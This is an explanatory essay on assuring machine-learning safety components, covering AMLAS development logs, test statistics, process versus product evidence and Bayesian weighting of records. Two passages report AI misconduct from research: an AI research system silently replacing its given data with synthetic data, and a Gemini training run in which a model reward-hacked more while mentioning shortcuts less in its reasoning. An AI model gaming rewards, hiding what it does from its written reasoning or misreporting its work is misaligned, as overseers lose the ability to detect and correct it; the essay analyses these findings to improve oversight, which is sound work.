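| Measure | Requirement | Internal test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Mathematical model built from 5,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
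| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

With an average of 15.94 timesteps, anywhere from none to 759 of the 1,000 missions could have exceeded the limit of 20, so the average does not show that any particular mission stayed within it. The developers recorded the time for each trial, so they could have counted the violations. The average is informative only when it is above 20, as it was in the trials that started near the obstacle, because some missions must then have exceeded the limit.

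The success rate is also too close to the 60% requirement to be convincing. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% interval is about 57% to 63%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would reach 60% in about a quarter of such tests. The developers would have needed about 626 successes to have reasonable confidence that the true rate was at least 60%.

The same caution applies to the apparent failure in the trials near the obstacle. With only 250 trials, the interval around 57.6% runs from about 51% to 64%, so the vehicle may be no worse at reaching the goal when it starts near the obstacle. The time it spent in unsafe zones is much clearer evidence of a problem.

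A reviewer could also have noticed that 7.56% of 1,000 trials is 75.6 collisions, which is impossible, so either the percentage or the number of trials must be wrong. The error does not change the verdict, since the rate is well below 10%, but it is a reason to ask for the original results.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* uses this vehicle to illustrate a method, and no one planned to deploy it. The verification also worked as intended, because the team returned to Stage 3 after seeing the results near the obstacle. But the developers had already concluded from the internal test that the vehicle met its requirements. A reviewer of the log and the test plan could have challenged that conclusion because of the use of an average, the missing inputs and the thin margin for success. The reviewer would have been much less likely to predict that the vehicle would do worse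 near the obstacle.

### When the developers write the log

Writing an entry late affects its records, demonstrations and reasons differently. Suppose a road-sign team writes its log a month after choosing the detector. The records may still be accurate if the team kept its files. A demonstration can be just as good, because the team can train the detector again with and without mix-up and compare the results. The reasons lose the most reliability, since the developers now know what happened and can easily give a reason that fits.

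For example, developers might stop training after ten passes because they need the computer for another project. If the detector then does well, they might sincerely remember the decision as a precaution against overfitting. A reviewer can't distinguish that explanation from a reason they had at the time. If they had written "we expect further training to reduce accuracy in fog" before the run, a later test could have proved them wrong. An entry written in advance is therefore more informative than one written afterwards, even if the words are the same.

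Teams often adopt AMLAS late. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* describes a 2024 safety case for a research vehicle, the Quanser QCar, in which researchers applied three stages of AMLAS to an existing component. The SMIRK team also built prototypes before adopting AMLAS. Borg and colleagues found that the lessons from the prototypes were still useful and that the early work sped up the safety engineering.

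That is plausible, but prototyping is also when a team discards most of its bad ideas, and a log that starts later can easily leave them out. The SMIRK log describes only the final recipe, while the lessons at the end of the paper include more about what failed. The team first gave the filter the entire camera image, but the background overwhelmed the small differences between a person and a cone. It then tried three ways of cutting out the detected object and kept the one that worked best. Knowing about these failures would help a later team, and a reviewer could use them to judge how much the SMIRK team had adapted the filter to its own images.

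Legal concerns can also make a log less useful, because a reviewer doesn't know whom to ask about an entry that has no author. The companies working on SMIRK were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so to keep the project going, the team largely removed the information about which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept this compromise as a threat to the validity of their work.

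### The burden on engineers

Medical companies have raised more ordinary objections to the log. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the practices of two manufacturers, in three one-hour workshops with each. One manufacturer's model helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram, and the other's identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care.

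Laher and colleagues describe the log as pivotal to AMLAS, but neither company was using one as part of a safety process. The second manufacturer warned that engineers want to deploy models and may regard safety work as a distraction from their main job. It suggested that the engineers mark the stages that most affect the model's performance and log every change to these "key pivots".

This would save time, and AMLAS itself calls only for key decisions. But engineers would have to know which decisions matter before they had measured the effects, and they would probably think of overall performance. In SMIRK, the filter removed false positives but otherwise barely changed the results on the internal test data. It then caused the system to miss one figure thousands of times. A team could reduce this risk by choosing its key decisions with the safety engineers and by logging any decision that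 affects which inputs the system ignores.

Two manufacturers are too few to represent the industry, and employees of both helped write the review. The review is still evidence that a company can deploy a medical model, or come close to deploying one, without the development log, on which half of the learning argument depends.

### Records that software makes

The manufacturers also thought that software should complete most logs. Experiment trackers already do part of this work. According to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), trackers such as MLflow record a model's parameters, its scores and the files from each run, but workflows still have to add the context of individual decisions. A tracker alone therefore does not document the reasons for those decisions.

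A tracker can also help with demonstrations. If it has saved two runs that differ only in whether the developers used mix-up, a reviewer can compare them even if nobody planned the comparison. If it has saved every run, the reviewer can count the candidates, which is needed to calculate the margin of error on the internal test.

Whether the log is complete depends on how the tracker works. *yProv4ML* (2025) describes a tool that saves the history of a training run in a standard format that other software can read. The tool saves what the user chooses to track, so a developer could leave out an embarrassing run by accident or on purpose. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a stricter system, for experiments run by language models, that requires a record of origin for every trial. All 1,445 trials had one, and the system classified the outcome of each, including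 the failures. A safety team could adopt the same rule by allowing only models from recorded runs into the internal test.

There is some evidence that such records help reviewers find mistakes. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. They used a language model to audit the research for four kinds of flaw, including leakage and the selection of results by test score. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the logs of the whole process.

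In one of their examples, an AI system replaced the data it had received with its own synthetic data. The log of the run included a reason, which was to make training or prototyping faster, but the finished paper did not mention the change. The development log in a safety case is more like the finished paper than the raw log, because developers write it afterwards for other people to read. AMLAS would therefore be stronger if it also required teams to keep the raw records and to link each development log entry to the runs behind it.

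The auditor was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and Luo and colleagues tested research on an artificial puzzle, using AI systems from 2025. A complete record also gives a human reviewer more to read. Thousands of pages of training scores would not have helped a reviewer find the weakness in SMIRK's threshold faster, because the important facts were the number of cylinder images and the absence of any other shape.

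### Who reviews the log

AMLAS dropped the separate review of the log that Picardi and colleagues had proposed. The SMIRK team had a suitable procedure for such a review, the Fagan inspection, and used it on its system requirements and data specification. Each reviewer first reads the document alone, from a particular point of view, and notes possible problems. The reviewers then discuss the whole document at a meeting, the authors correct it, and the people who found the problems check the corrections. Borg and colleagues do not report inspecting the development log in this way.

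Reviewers of a log need access to the safety requirements and the test results, because few of the flaws in these two cases are visible in a single entry. A reviewer would have to compare the SMIRK threshold with the number of cylinder images, which is in the data section, to see the problem with it. The problem with the vehicle's 48 inputs is also easy to miss unless the reviewer checks whether they include the 20-timestep limit. These checks take only simple arithmetic or careful reading, so a team could do them even if it could not train another 59 models.

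The best time for this review is before the internal test, when the developers can still easily change the reward function, the inputs or the validation images, and the reviewer doesn't yet know which model passed. A second, shorter review after the test could compare the reasons with the results. For SMIRK, the reviewer would have found that the threshold chosen to keep false positives at 0.1% had produced a rate of 0.42%, and could have required the developers to add that result to the entry.

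## Evidence about the process and evidence about the model

Engineers were arguing about process evidence long before they kept development logs for neural networks. In the 1980s airliners began to depend on software for flight control, and regulators had to decide whether it was safe without being able to measure how often it would fail. *Design for Validation* gives the example of the Airbus A320. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the aircraft, although its head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. The authority could still ask how engineers had written and checked the programs, and the dispute is about how strongly such evidence supports a claim that the software is safe.

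### The limits of testing

The usual limit for a failure that would destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). At λ = 10⁻⁹, this chance falls to 5% only after about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. Testing on a thousand computers in parallel would still take 340 years, and the engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the program.

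*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that a shorter test provides little assurance. If assessors start with no view about λ and then see t hours without a failure, they should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t / (t + s). After 10,000 failure-free hours, they should put the chance of a failure in the next ten at about 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the limit for a ten-hour flight.

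Many engineers have used this result to argue for process evidence:

1. Some software has to fail less than once in a billion hours.
2. No feasible test can establish such a low rate.
3. Somebody still has to decide whether to use the software.
4. Apart from tests, the main evidence available is how engineers built it.
5. The decision therefore has to rest partly on process evidence.

Safety standards follow similar reasoning. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends stricter techniques as the tolerable failure rate falls. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, even though the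 standard states elsewhere that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Hawkins and colleagues continue this tradition in AMLAS by asking for assurance of the learning process, on the grounds that engineers expect process assurance for traditional software.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted the premises about testing, but they did not think process evidence could make up for what testing lacks. They found arguments from good engineering practice insufficient, and found that combining them with tests helps but does not solve the problem. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in operation. The premises equally support the conclusion that engineers should claim less. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,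 describes the levels of reliability that they can justify scientifically as relatively modest.

Premise 4 also leaves out any understanding of the system's internal design and operation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, agree that testing is not enough for very high confidence, but they want a thorough understanding of this kind in addition. A log can help someone understand ordinary software that well, but nobody understands a large neural network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to reduce how much a system relies on its learned parts by guarding them with simpler components that engineers understand. For the road-sign detector, the guard might be a program that slows the car near every junction on its map, whether or not the detector reports a sign.

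The argument from very low failure rates applies more directly to the whole car than to the detector. The detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of frames, and a team can test a figure like that with a few thousand signs. The car as a whole needs a much lower failure rate. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate, a manufacturer would need 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car did no worse. The detector's target in AMLAS can be modest because the rest of the car is supposed to cope with individual missed frames.

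The team testing the detector will run out of new kinds of image long before it runs out of time. If nobody has photographed a sign through a dirty lens, testing on a million more photographs taken through clean lenses will not show how the detector performs when the lens is dirty. For a learned model, premise 2 should therefore be that no feasible test covers all the conditions of use. Process evidence would have to justify confidence about conditions that the team did not test, which is harder than it was for conventional software.

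### What following a process predicts

In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid, a software safety researcher at York, made the best-known objection to relying on process evidence. Standards require stricter processes for more dangerous software, as though each process delivered a certain level of safety. But to infer a failure rate from a process, engineers would need to know how often software built that way had achieved it. They have very little such data, so a certificate of compliance can't support a claim about any particular failure rate.

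DO-178C partly supports this objection. It gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of development because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. So although certification requires meeting the 71 objectives, the standard attaches no failure rate to meeting them. A committee of the US National Research Council reached a related conclusion in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). It considered a good process necessary, but also wanted developers to state explicitly what properties the software has and give direct evidence for them.

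A development practice may reduce faults even if nobody knows by how much. But without some idea of the size of the effect, a regulator can't decide how much testing a good process should replace. Although certified aircraft software has a very good record, the aircraft also have duplicate computers, trained pilots and long flight-test programmes, and their makers can afford skilled engineers, so the record does not isolate the effect of the process. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, did not want to abandon process evidence, but they listed more rigour in its use among the field's research priorities.

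A computer can repeat the same training procedure 59 times, so developers of learned models can measure how often the automated part of their process produces an acceptable model. Neither side in the old dispute had this kind of evidence, because no company will pay 59 teams to write the same braking program by the same process and count how many of the programs are safe. Such evidence partly weakens McDermid's objection, but only for the tested conditions and the part of the process that a computer repeats. People decide once which roads to photograph and how to label a half-hidden sign, so a mistake in those decisions will affect all 59 models.

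### When paperwork replaces thinking

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the *Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it had missed the fire hazard that probably caused the loss. They had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and proposed the name "risk case" to discourage writers from starting with the conclusion that the aircraft is safe.

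This is worse than wasted effort, because a long safety case can persuade others to stop looking for problems. Developers of a detector face the same temptation if they begin the log after the model has passed its internal test, because they already believe the model is good and need only supporting reasons to fill in the blanks in the argument pattern.

Rae and Provan (2019) describe the general problem in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*. Safety work is what an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits and hazard logs, while the safety of work is how well the organisation protects people from harm. Safety work can satisfy managers, customers and regulators without reducing the danger, so an organisation can keep doing it for reasons that have little to do with preventing accidents. Reviewers can check whether a development log contributes to the safety of work by asking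 which decisions changed because of it. If they read forty entries and the team never ran another test or trained another model as a result, the log has probably not made the detector safer, even if it is well written.

One risk of process arguments is that people can write them with little or no understanding of the technical design, as Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023) note in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*. An assurance specialist can take a standard, list its activities and cite a document for each. In what they call a product argument, engineers who know the system explain how its design controls risk.

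They built such an argument for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its protection system cost about $200 million and protects equipment worth $4.75 billion from the energy of the collider's beam. The argument has more than 500 nodes. They wrote it using eliminative argumentation, a method of listing reasons to doubt each claim and then trying to remove each doubt with evidence. They found gaps in the public documentation and links between subsystems that interested CERN's experts, but no unknown vulnerability. The system had already run for well over a decade, so there may have been few vulnerabilities left to find. The exercise therefore doesn't show that product arguments are better at exposing faults in a new design.

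The developers of a road-sign detector couldn't write this kind of argument about how their model works internally, because they don't know how its weights distinguish a stop sign from a red balloon. They can still use the method on their log. For example, if they claimed that early stopping prevented overfitting, they would have to write down the doubt that the loss may have been calculated on the training images, and answer it.

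Checking that a process argument is complete is easier than checking that it is right. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations*, by Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez, presents software that checks for completeness. The program compares a standard's requirements with an engineer's description of the planned process and reports missing details, such as the skills a designer needs. Once the engineer has filled the gaps, the program generates the argument. Ul Muram and colleagues illustrate this on spacecraft control software and conclude that the finished argument allows greater confidence in the software's safety.

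That conclusion also assumes that people with the listed skills will do the listed tasks well. Ul Muram and colleagues say that process arguments can't ensure that the evidence is sufficient. A similar program for AMLAS could confirm that every log entry includes a decision, a reason and a measurement. An entry for SMIRK's confidence threshold would pass, although the developers had tested the threshold against only one shape of object. An entry saying "we chose YOLO because it is an appropriate type of model" would also pass, unless the program could detect that the reason only repeats claim G4.5.

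### Tying each record to a result

York researchers have long defended a position between these two. In *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (2006), Habli and Kelly put product evidence first and used process evidence to explain why anyone should trust it. The confidence arguments of 2011, from which AMLAS takes its assurance claim points, work on the same principle. The reasoning behind it is roughly this:

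1. A test result can mislead for particular reasons.
2. Some facts about the process make one of those reasons more or less likely.
3. Evidence of such a fact therefore affects how far to trust the result.
4. A fact about the process that affects no result, and no other claim about the product, adds nothing to the safety argument.

Take a detector that scores 0.92 on the internal test images. A reviewer could list what might be wrong with the score and ask for the matching records:

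| What could make the score misleading | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| The detector trained on other frames of the test signs | File lists for each data set |
| The labellers drew inaccurate boxes | A second person's labels for a sample of images |
| The car contains a different version of the model | Digital fingerprints of the tested and installed files |
| The scoring program has a fault | Its output for images with known answers |
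| The detector was the luckiest of many candidates | The number of candidates tested |

None of these records contains a reason for choosing a learning rate or a type of network. Much of the development log consists of such reasons, but the score of 0.92 means the same whether the team chose its learning rate carefully or by accident. The records in the table are relevant to J4.1, the justification for relying on the internal test results, and to the corresponding claims in verification.

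AMLAS therefore follows only part of the York principle. It keeps the learning argument out of the direct argument for safety, as the principle requires. But it attaches the learning argument to the model in general, and most of its claims are about the quality of the developers' decisions. To apply the principle fully, a team would have to state which result or property each log entry helps a reviewer to trust.

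*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and Hawkins, 2019) addressed this problem for automated driving before AMLAS appeared. It presents a framework for judging what performance evidence contributes to a safety case. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), also from York, go further and write that following prescribed processes is no longer enough for a convincing argument.

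#### The 4+1 principles

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and Kelly tried to identify what the various software safety standards have in common. They arrived at four principles and one more that applies to all of them, hence "4+1":

- Engineers define safety requirements that address the software's contribution to the hazards of the system.
- They preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down into more detailed ones.
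- The software satisfies the requirements.
- Engineers identify and control hazardous behaviour that the software's own design could introduce.
- The "+1" is that confidence in the other four should match the software's contribution to risk.

None of the principles prescribes a process. In AMLAS, the first two stages cover defining requirements and preserving their intent, and verification checks that the model satisfies them. The learning argument mostly serves the "+1" principle, since it adds confidence.

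Hazardous behaviour introduced by the design gets much less attention, although a lot of it begins in model learning. SMIRK's developers added a filter to reduce false alarms, and it caused the system to ignore a road worker. The verification team may catch such a problem if its images happen to include a person the system ignores. None of the learning argument's six claims covers whether the developers looked for new dangers created by their own decisions. A team could add such a claim and support it by recording how each key decision could make the model more dangerous and which test would reveal this. These records would be evidence about the process, but each would lead to a test result about the model.

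The "+1" is also a reason to vary the effort. A detector that is the car's only way to detect a stop sign needs a stronger argument than one backed by an accurate map. The learning pattern has the same claims in both cases, so the developers must decide how much evidence each claim needs.

#### Showing that the developers did enough

Process evidence can also directly support the claim that developers reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as companies in Britain generally must. This means taking every precaution unless the expense and effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Developers therefore need to describe the alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. A test score can't show that they did enough, because a detector may score 0.92 when another week of training would have produced 0.95.

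This gives the development log a clear use, but the log still isn't evidence that the risk is acceptable. A detector that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still be too dangerous to put in a car. The safety case has to show separately that the risk is below a fixed limit, and for that the reviewer needs results from the detector itself.

### From coding rules to training practices

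The case for process assurance in AMLAS comes from conventional software, so the comparison between coding and training matters. MISRA C, a widely used set of rules for programs in cars, forbids a function from calling itself, because a long chain of such calls can use up the computer's memory. If programmers obey the rule, the program can't fail in this way. A tool can also check the finished code for violations, so nobody has to trust that the programmers obeyed the rule.

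Some practices in the learning stage resemble this rule and others don't.

| Practice | Fault it addresses | How to check the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all weights non-negative in a braking-distance network | Predicted distance falls as speed rises | Inspect the weights |
| Keep all frames of one sign in the same data set | Inflated test score | Repeat the split from the file lists |
| Reproduce a published result before training | Faulty installation of the training software | Repeat the run |
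| Stop training early | Overfitting | Compare training and validation losses |
| Add artificial lens scratches to the images | Missed signs behind a scratched lens | Photograph signs through a scratched lens |
| Search for better hyperparameters | None in particular | Test the model |
| Choose a widely used detector | None in particular | Test the model |

Only the non-negative weights work like MISRA's rule. They make a fault impossible, and anyone can confirm this from the finished product. Keeping frames together and reproducing a published result also address known faults, but these are in the measurement and the tools rather than the model. Early stopping and artificial scratches target known weaknesses of the model, but the team must test the model to find out how much they reduce those weaknesses, if at all.

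A hyperparameter search and a popular architecture may well improve the model, but neither excludes any particular fault. They are the main subjects of claims G4.5 and G4.6, so the comparison with coding rules is weakest for those two of the three claims that rest on the log.

Checks on test coverage also transfer poorly to neural networks. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires engineers to show that their tests have exercised each decision in the code, including the separate effect of each condition within it. Such tests can reveal a fault in a branch that runs only when, say, two sensors disagree. An ordinary neural network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications on every image, so one photograph of an empty road executes almost all of the code. A tester could therefore report complete coverage and know almost nothing about whether the network recognizes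 stop signs.

These differences reflect a disagreement about where faults come from. Ordinary software does not wear out, so its faults come from people, who misread a requirement or forget a case. A process that helps people make fewer mistakes or catch more of them should therefore reduce faults. Developers of learned models make such mistakes too, such as mislabeling an image or applying a penalty to the wrong text. But a different random seed can be enough to produce a faulty detector without any identifiable mistake by the developers, and following the same training recipe more carefully won't prevent this.

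*Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares the assurance of machine learning with that of both people and software. The comparison with people helps explain why process evidence sometimes works well. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes and may include no fog, no snow and no child running into the road. Examiners can still infer a good deal from it because they have long experience of how people who take lessons and pass the test drive in other conditions. A sign detector that performs perfectly for 40 minutes on a sunny afternoon might miss every sign in snow. A training record becomes more informative as people learn how similar models behave outside their tests, and they still have little such experience with neural networks.

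### A penalty applied to the wrong text

A recent case from Google shows how one fact about training can change the interpretation of a result. It concerns large language models, which are outside the scope of AMLAS. These models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers without solving the problem.

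*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which developers penalised shortcuts and the penalty accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results. In the table, the first two measures are set to 100 at the start of training.

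| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-related words in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the model was cheating more, even though talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who read only the reasoning could sensibly have concluded that it was cheating less. If the solutions' features track the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

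Google also examined a comparable run made after developers had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, though the two runs may have differed in other ways. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these results alongside a benchmark of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini models generally score higher on it than OpenAI's. The better a model is at controlling its written reasoning, the less readers can learn from a clean transcript about what the model did.

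The most useful kind of process evidence here is which text the penalty applied to, rather than how careful anyone was. Once reviewers know this, they should look at the solutions instead of treating a drop in shortcut-related words as good news. Whether test images were new to a detector similarly determines what its score means.

A development log in the AMLAS style might not have shown that the penalty was applied to the reasoning, because the developers did this by accident and could not have recorded it as a decision. The entry "We penalised shortcuts to encourage honest solutions" would have been true and given a good reason, but it would have reassured a reviewer more than it should have. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have needed the training code or its settings. Records of what the software did are therefore a better defence against accidents than records of what the developers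 meant to do.

The road-sign team could make a similar mistake within the scope of AMLAS. Suppose it examines its detector with heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A map centred on the sign suggests that the detector is not relying on the pole or the sky. If the team then adds a training penalty for maps that fall outside the sign, the detector may learn to produce maps centred on the sign while still relying on the background. The maps would then be weaker evidence of what the detector relies on, and a reviewer would need a record of the penalty to know this.

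### Evidence on whether AMLAS works

Process evidence might also be valuable because having to produce it makes teams work better. If so, teams that use AMLAS should build safer models, or at least catch more of their mistakes. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were still evaluating the method through research case studies. They expected qualitative findings on whether AMLAS is feasible and how effectively it generates a clear safety case. A clear safety case would help reviewers, but the detector it describes could still be poor.

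By then they could report that AMLAS had been used. Their examples include the AI Clinician, SMIRK and a wildfire alert system, for which some of AMLAS's developers completed every stage. The safety case for the wildfire system deals with two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. AMLAS has also contributed to guidance for British defence, the National Health Service in England and the international car industry. This shows that engineers can apply the method in several fields and that public bodies find it credible. Standards bodies adopted the older process requirements on similar grounds, and McDermid complained that nobody had then measured what those requirements achieved.

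One of the applications gives more direct evidence, both for and against the method. A team used AMLAS for a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis and was in clinical trials and clinical use by 2025. During deployment, the team discovered a hazardous condition that it had not identified at the design stage. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the map shown to the doctor. But AMLAS also asks teams to keep monitoring a system in use, and the discovery led the team to revise its hazard analysis, as the method intends.

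The example provides little information about the learning argument. Developers could have documented every hyperparameter and still missed the problem, because they had not recognised an incomplete map as a danger and so had no requirement to test against.

Paterson and colleagues welcome independent studies such as the one on SMIRK, but they report no comparison between teams that used AMLAS and teams that did not. Few companies would run such a trial, because it would be expensive. Even if AMLAS had a large benefit, such as cutting the share of teams that produce an unsafe detector from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 120 teams in each group, all building the same detector, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

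A trial with reviewers would cost much less and would suit the learning argument better, since that argument is meant to help someone judge a model. Researchers could prepare a few dozen safety cases and plant a fault in half of them, such as near-duplicate test images or a threshold validated on one object. One group of reviewers would get only the test results, a second would also get the development log, and a third would get all of that plus the code and the raw training records. Each reviewer could judge many cases, and the researchers would count the faults each group found and the sound models it wrongly rejected.

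Luo and colleagues provide a partial precedent. The AI auditor they tested did better once it had the code and the complete logs. Their comparison did not include a short account written by the developers, which is what AMLAS requires, so the trial would need to measure how much of the benefit such an account can provide.

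## How to measure the weight of a development record

A good development log makes most reviewers more confident in the model. How much more confident they should be depends on how likely the team would have been to produce the same log for a bad model. If M is the claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements and L is the log, the comparison is a likelihood ratio:

ratio = P(L if M is true) / P(L if M is false)

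This ratio is the log's evidential weight. By Bayes' theorem, a reviewer should use it to update the odds on M:

odds after reading the log = odds before × ratio

Even odds mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 5 to 1 mean 83%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 reduces them.

### Why most entries weigh little

The percentages in this table are invented. They give the share of teams whose log would contain each entry.

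| Entry | Teams with a good detector | Teams with a bad detector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We stopped training early to avoid overfitting." | 90% | 88% | 1.02 |
| Twenty other models trained with the same recipe all scored at least 0.90 in dense fog. | 40% | 8% | 5 |
| Five of those twenty models scored below 0.90. | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |

The first entry raises a reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 51%, because nearly every competent team would write it, including those whose detectors turned out badly. It may be true, and the precaution was sensible. The second entry raises confidence from 50% to 83%, because a team with a bad recipe would seldom get that result. The third lowers it from 50% to 20%.

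A missing entry also has a weight. The second entry is absent from the logs of 60% of the teams with a good detector and 92% of the others, so its absence has a ratio of 0.65 and lowers confidence to 39%. In general, an entry can raise confidence only if its absence would lower it, so an explanation of early stopping should reassure a reviewer only if they would worry when it was missing.

If AMLAS required every team to train twenty other models, a reviewer would learn nothing from knowing that a team had done so, but could still learn from the models' scores. The entries that carry the most weight are therefore those with results that could have been bad. They carry even more if the developers could not have left out bad results, for example because software recorded every run.

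### A worked example

Suppose a detector fails on a stop sign if it misses the sign in every frame as the car approaches. A reviewer thinks the detector's failure rate is equally likely to be one sign in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) or one in 100 (10⁻²). The detector then passes 300 independent tests. The chance of this is 0.9999³⁰⁰ = 0.970 at the lower rate and 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049 at the higher one. The result is about 20 times as likely at the lower rate, so the reviewer should be 95% confident in that rate. A development log that is 5 times as likely at the lower rate raises the odds to about 99 to 1, or 99%.

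Now suppose the two possible failure rates are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. A detector passes the same 300 tests with probability 0.997 at the lower rate and 0.741 at the higher one, so the likelihood ratio for passing them all is only 1.35.

| Possible failure rates | Confidence in the lower rate after 300 tests | After the tests and the log | Further tests that would do as much as the log |
|---|---|---|---|
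| 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² | 95% | 99% | about 160 |
| 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³ | 57% | 87% | about 1,600 |

The log matters much more in the second case, where the tests barely help distinguish the two rates, but so does a mistake about the log's ratio. Mistaking a ratio of 1 for 5 raises the reviewer's confidence from 57% to 87% in the second case, but only from 95% to 99% in the first.

The ratio is also harder to measure in the second case. Researchers would need finished detectors, some with a failure rate near 10⁻⁵ and others near 10⁻³, to see how often each kind came with such a log. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻³ for one detector takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, so a study of 60 detectors would need about 180,000 tests. Ruling out a rate of 10⁻² would take a tenth as many.

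The researchers also can't measure the ratio for the easier case and reuse it for the harder one. A log might help a reviewer tell a careless team from a careful one, and so a rate of 10⁻² from one of 10⁻⁴, but contain nothing that helps tell 10⁻³ from 10⁻⁵.

### Records that change what a test is worth

Process evidence can also affect confidence indirectly, by changing the ratio of the tests. For the first pair of rates, if the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of leakage so severe that any detector would pass, a detector with the higher failure rate passes all 300 tests with probability 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 = 0.144. This lowers the ratio of the tests from 20 to 6.8, and the reviewer's confidence from 95% to 87%.

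Testing on 3,000 signs from the same source would raise the ratio only to 7.7, and no number of signs could raise it above 10, because a bad detector would still have at least a 10% chance of passing. A list of files that ruled out leakage would restore the ratio to 20 and the reviewer's confidence that the detector is good to 95%. If the list confirmed the leakage, the tests would provide no evidence and the reviewer's confidence would return to 50%. The list is evidence about the detector's quality only when combined with test results, but here it is more useful than 2,700 further tests.

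### Conservative Bayesian inference

The worked example uses only two possible failure rates, but a real detector could have any rate, and few reviewers could say how likely each one is. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed, needs only the reviewer's probability θ that the system has no critical faults. The method then gives the most pessimistic answer consistent with that belief.

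Suppose the system has run for n hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another m hours is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates p per hour, of

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

With θ = 0.95 and m = 10n, the minimum is about 96%. If n is 10,000 hours, the worst rate is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. A system with that rate would probably survive the 10,000-hour test but fail in the next 100,000 hours. Without any prior belief in the system, Littlewood and Strigini's rule gives a 9% chance of surviving those 100,000 hours.

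Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, use this result to explain how regulators can approve aircraft software after a feasible amount of testing. They add that regulators initially need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, rather than in the fleet's whole life, and can repeat the calculation as flying hours accumulate.

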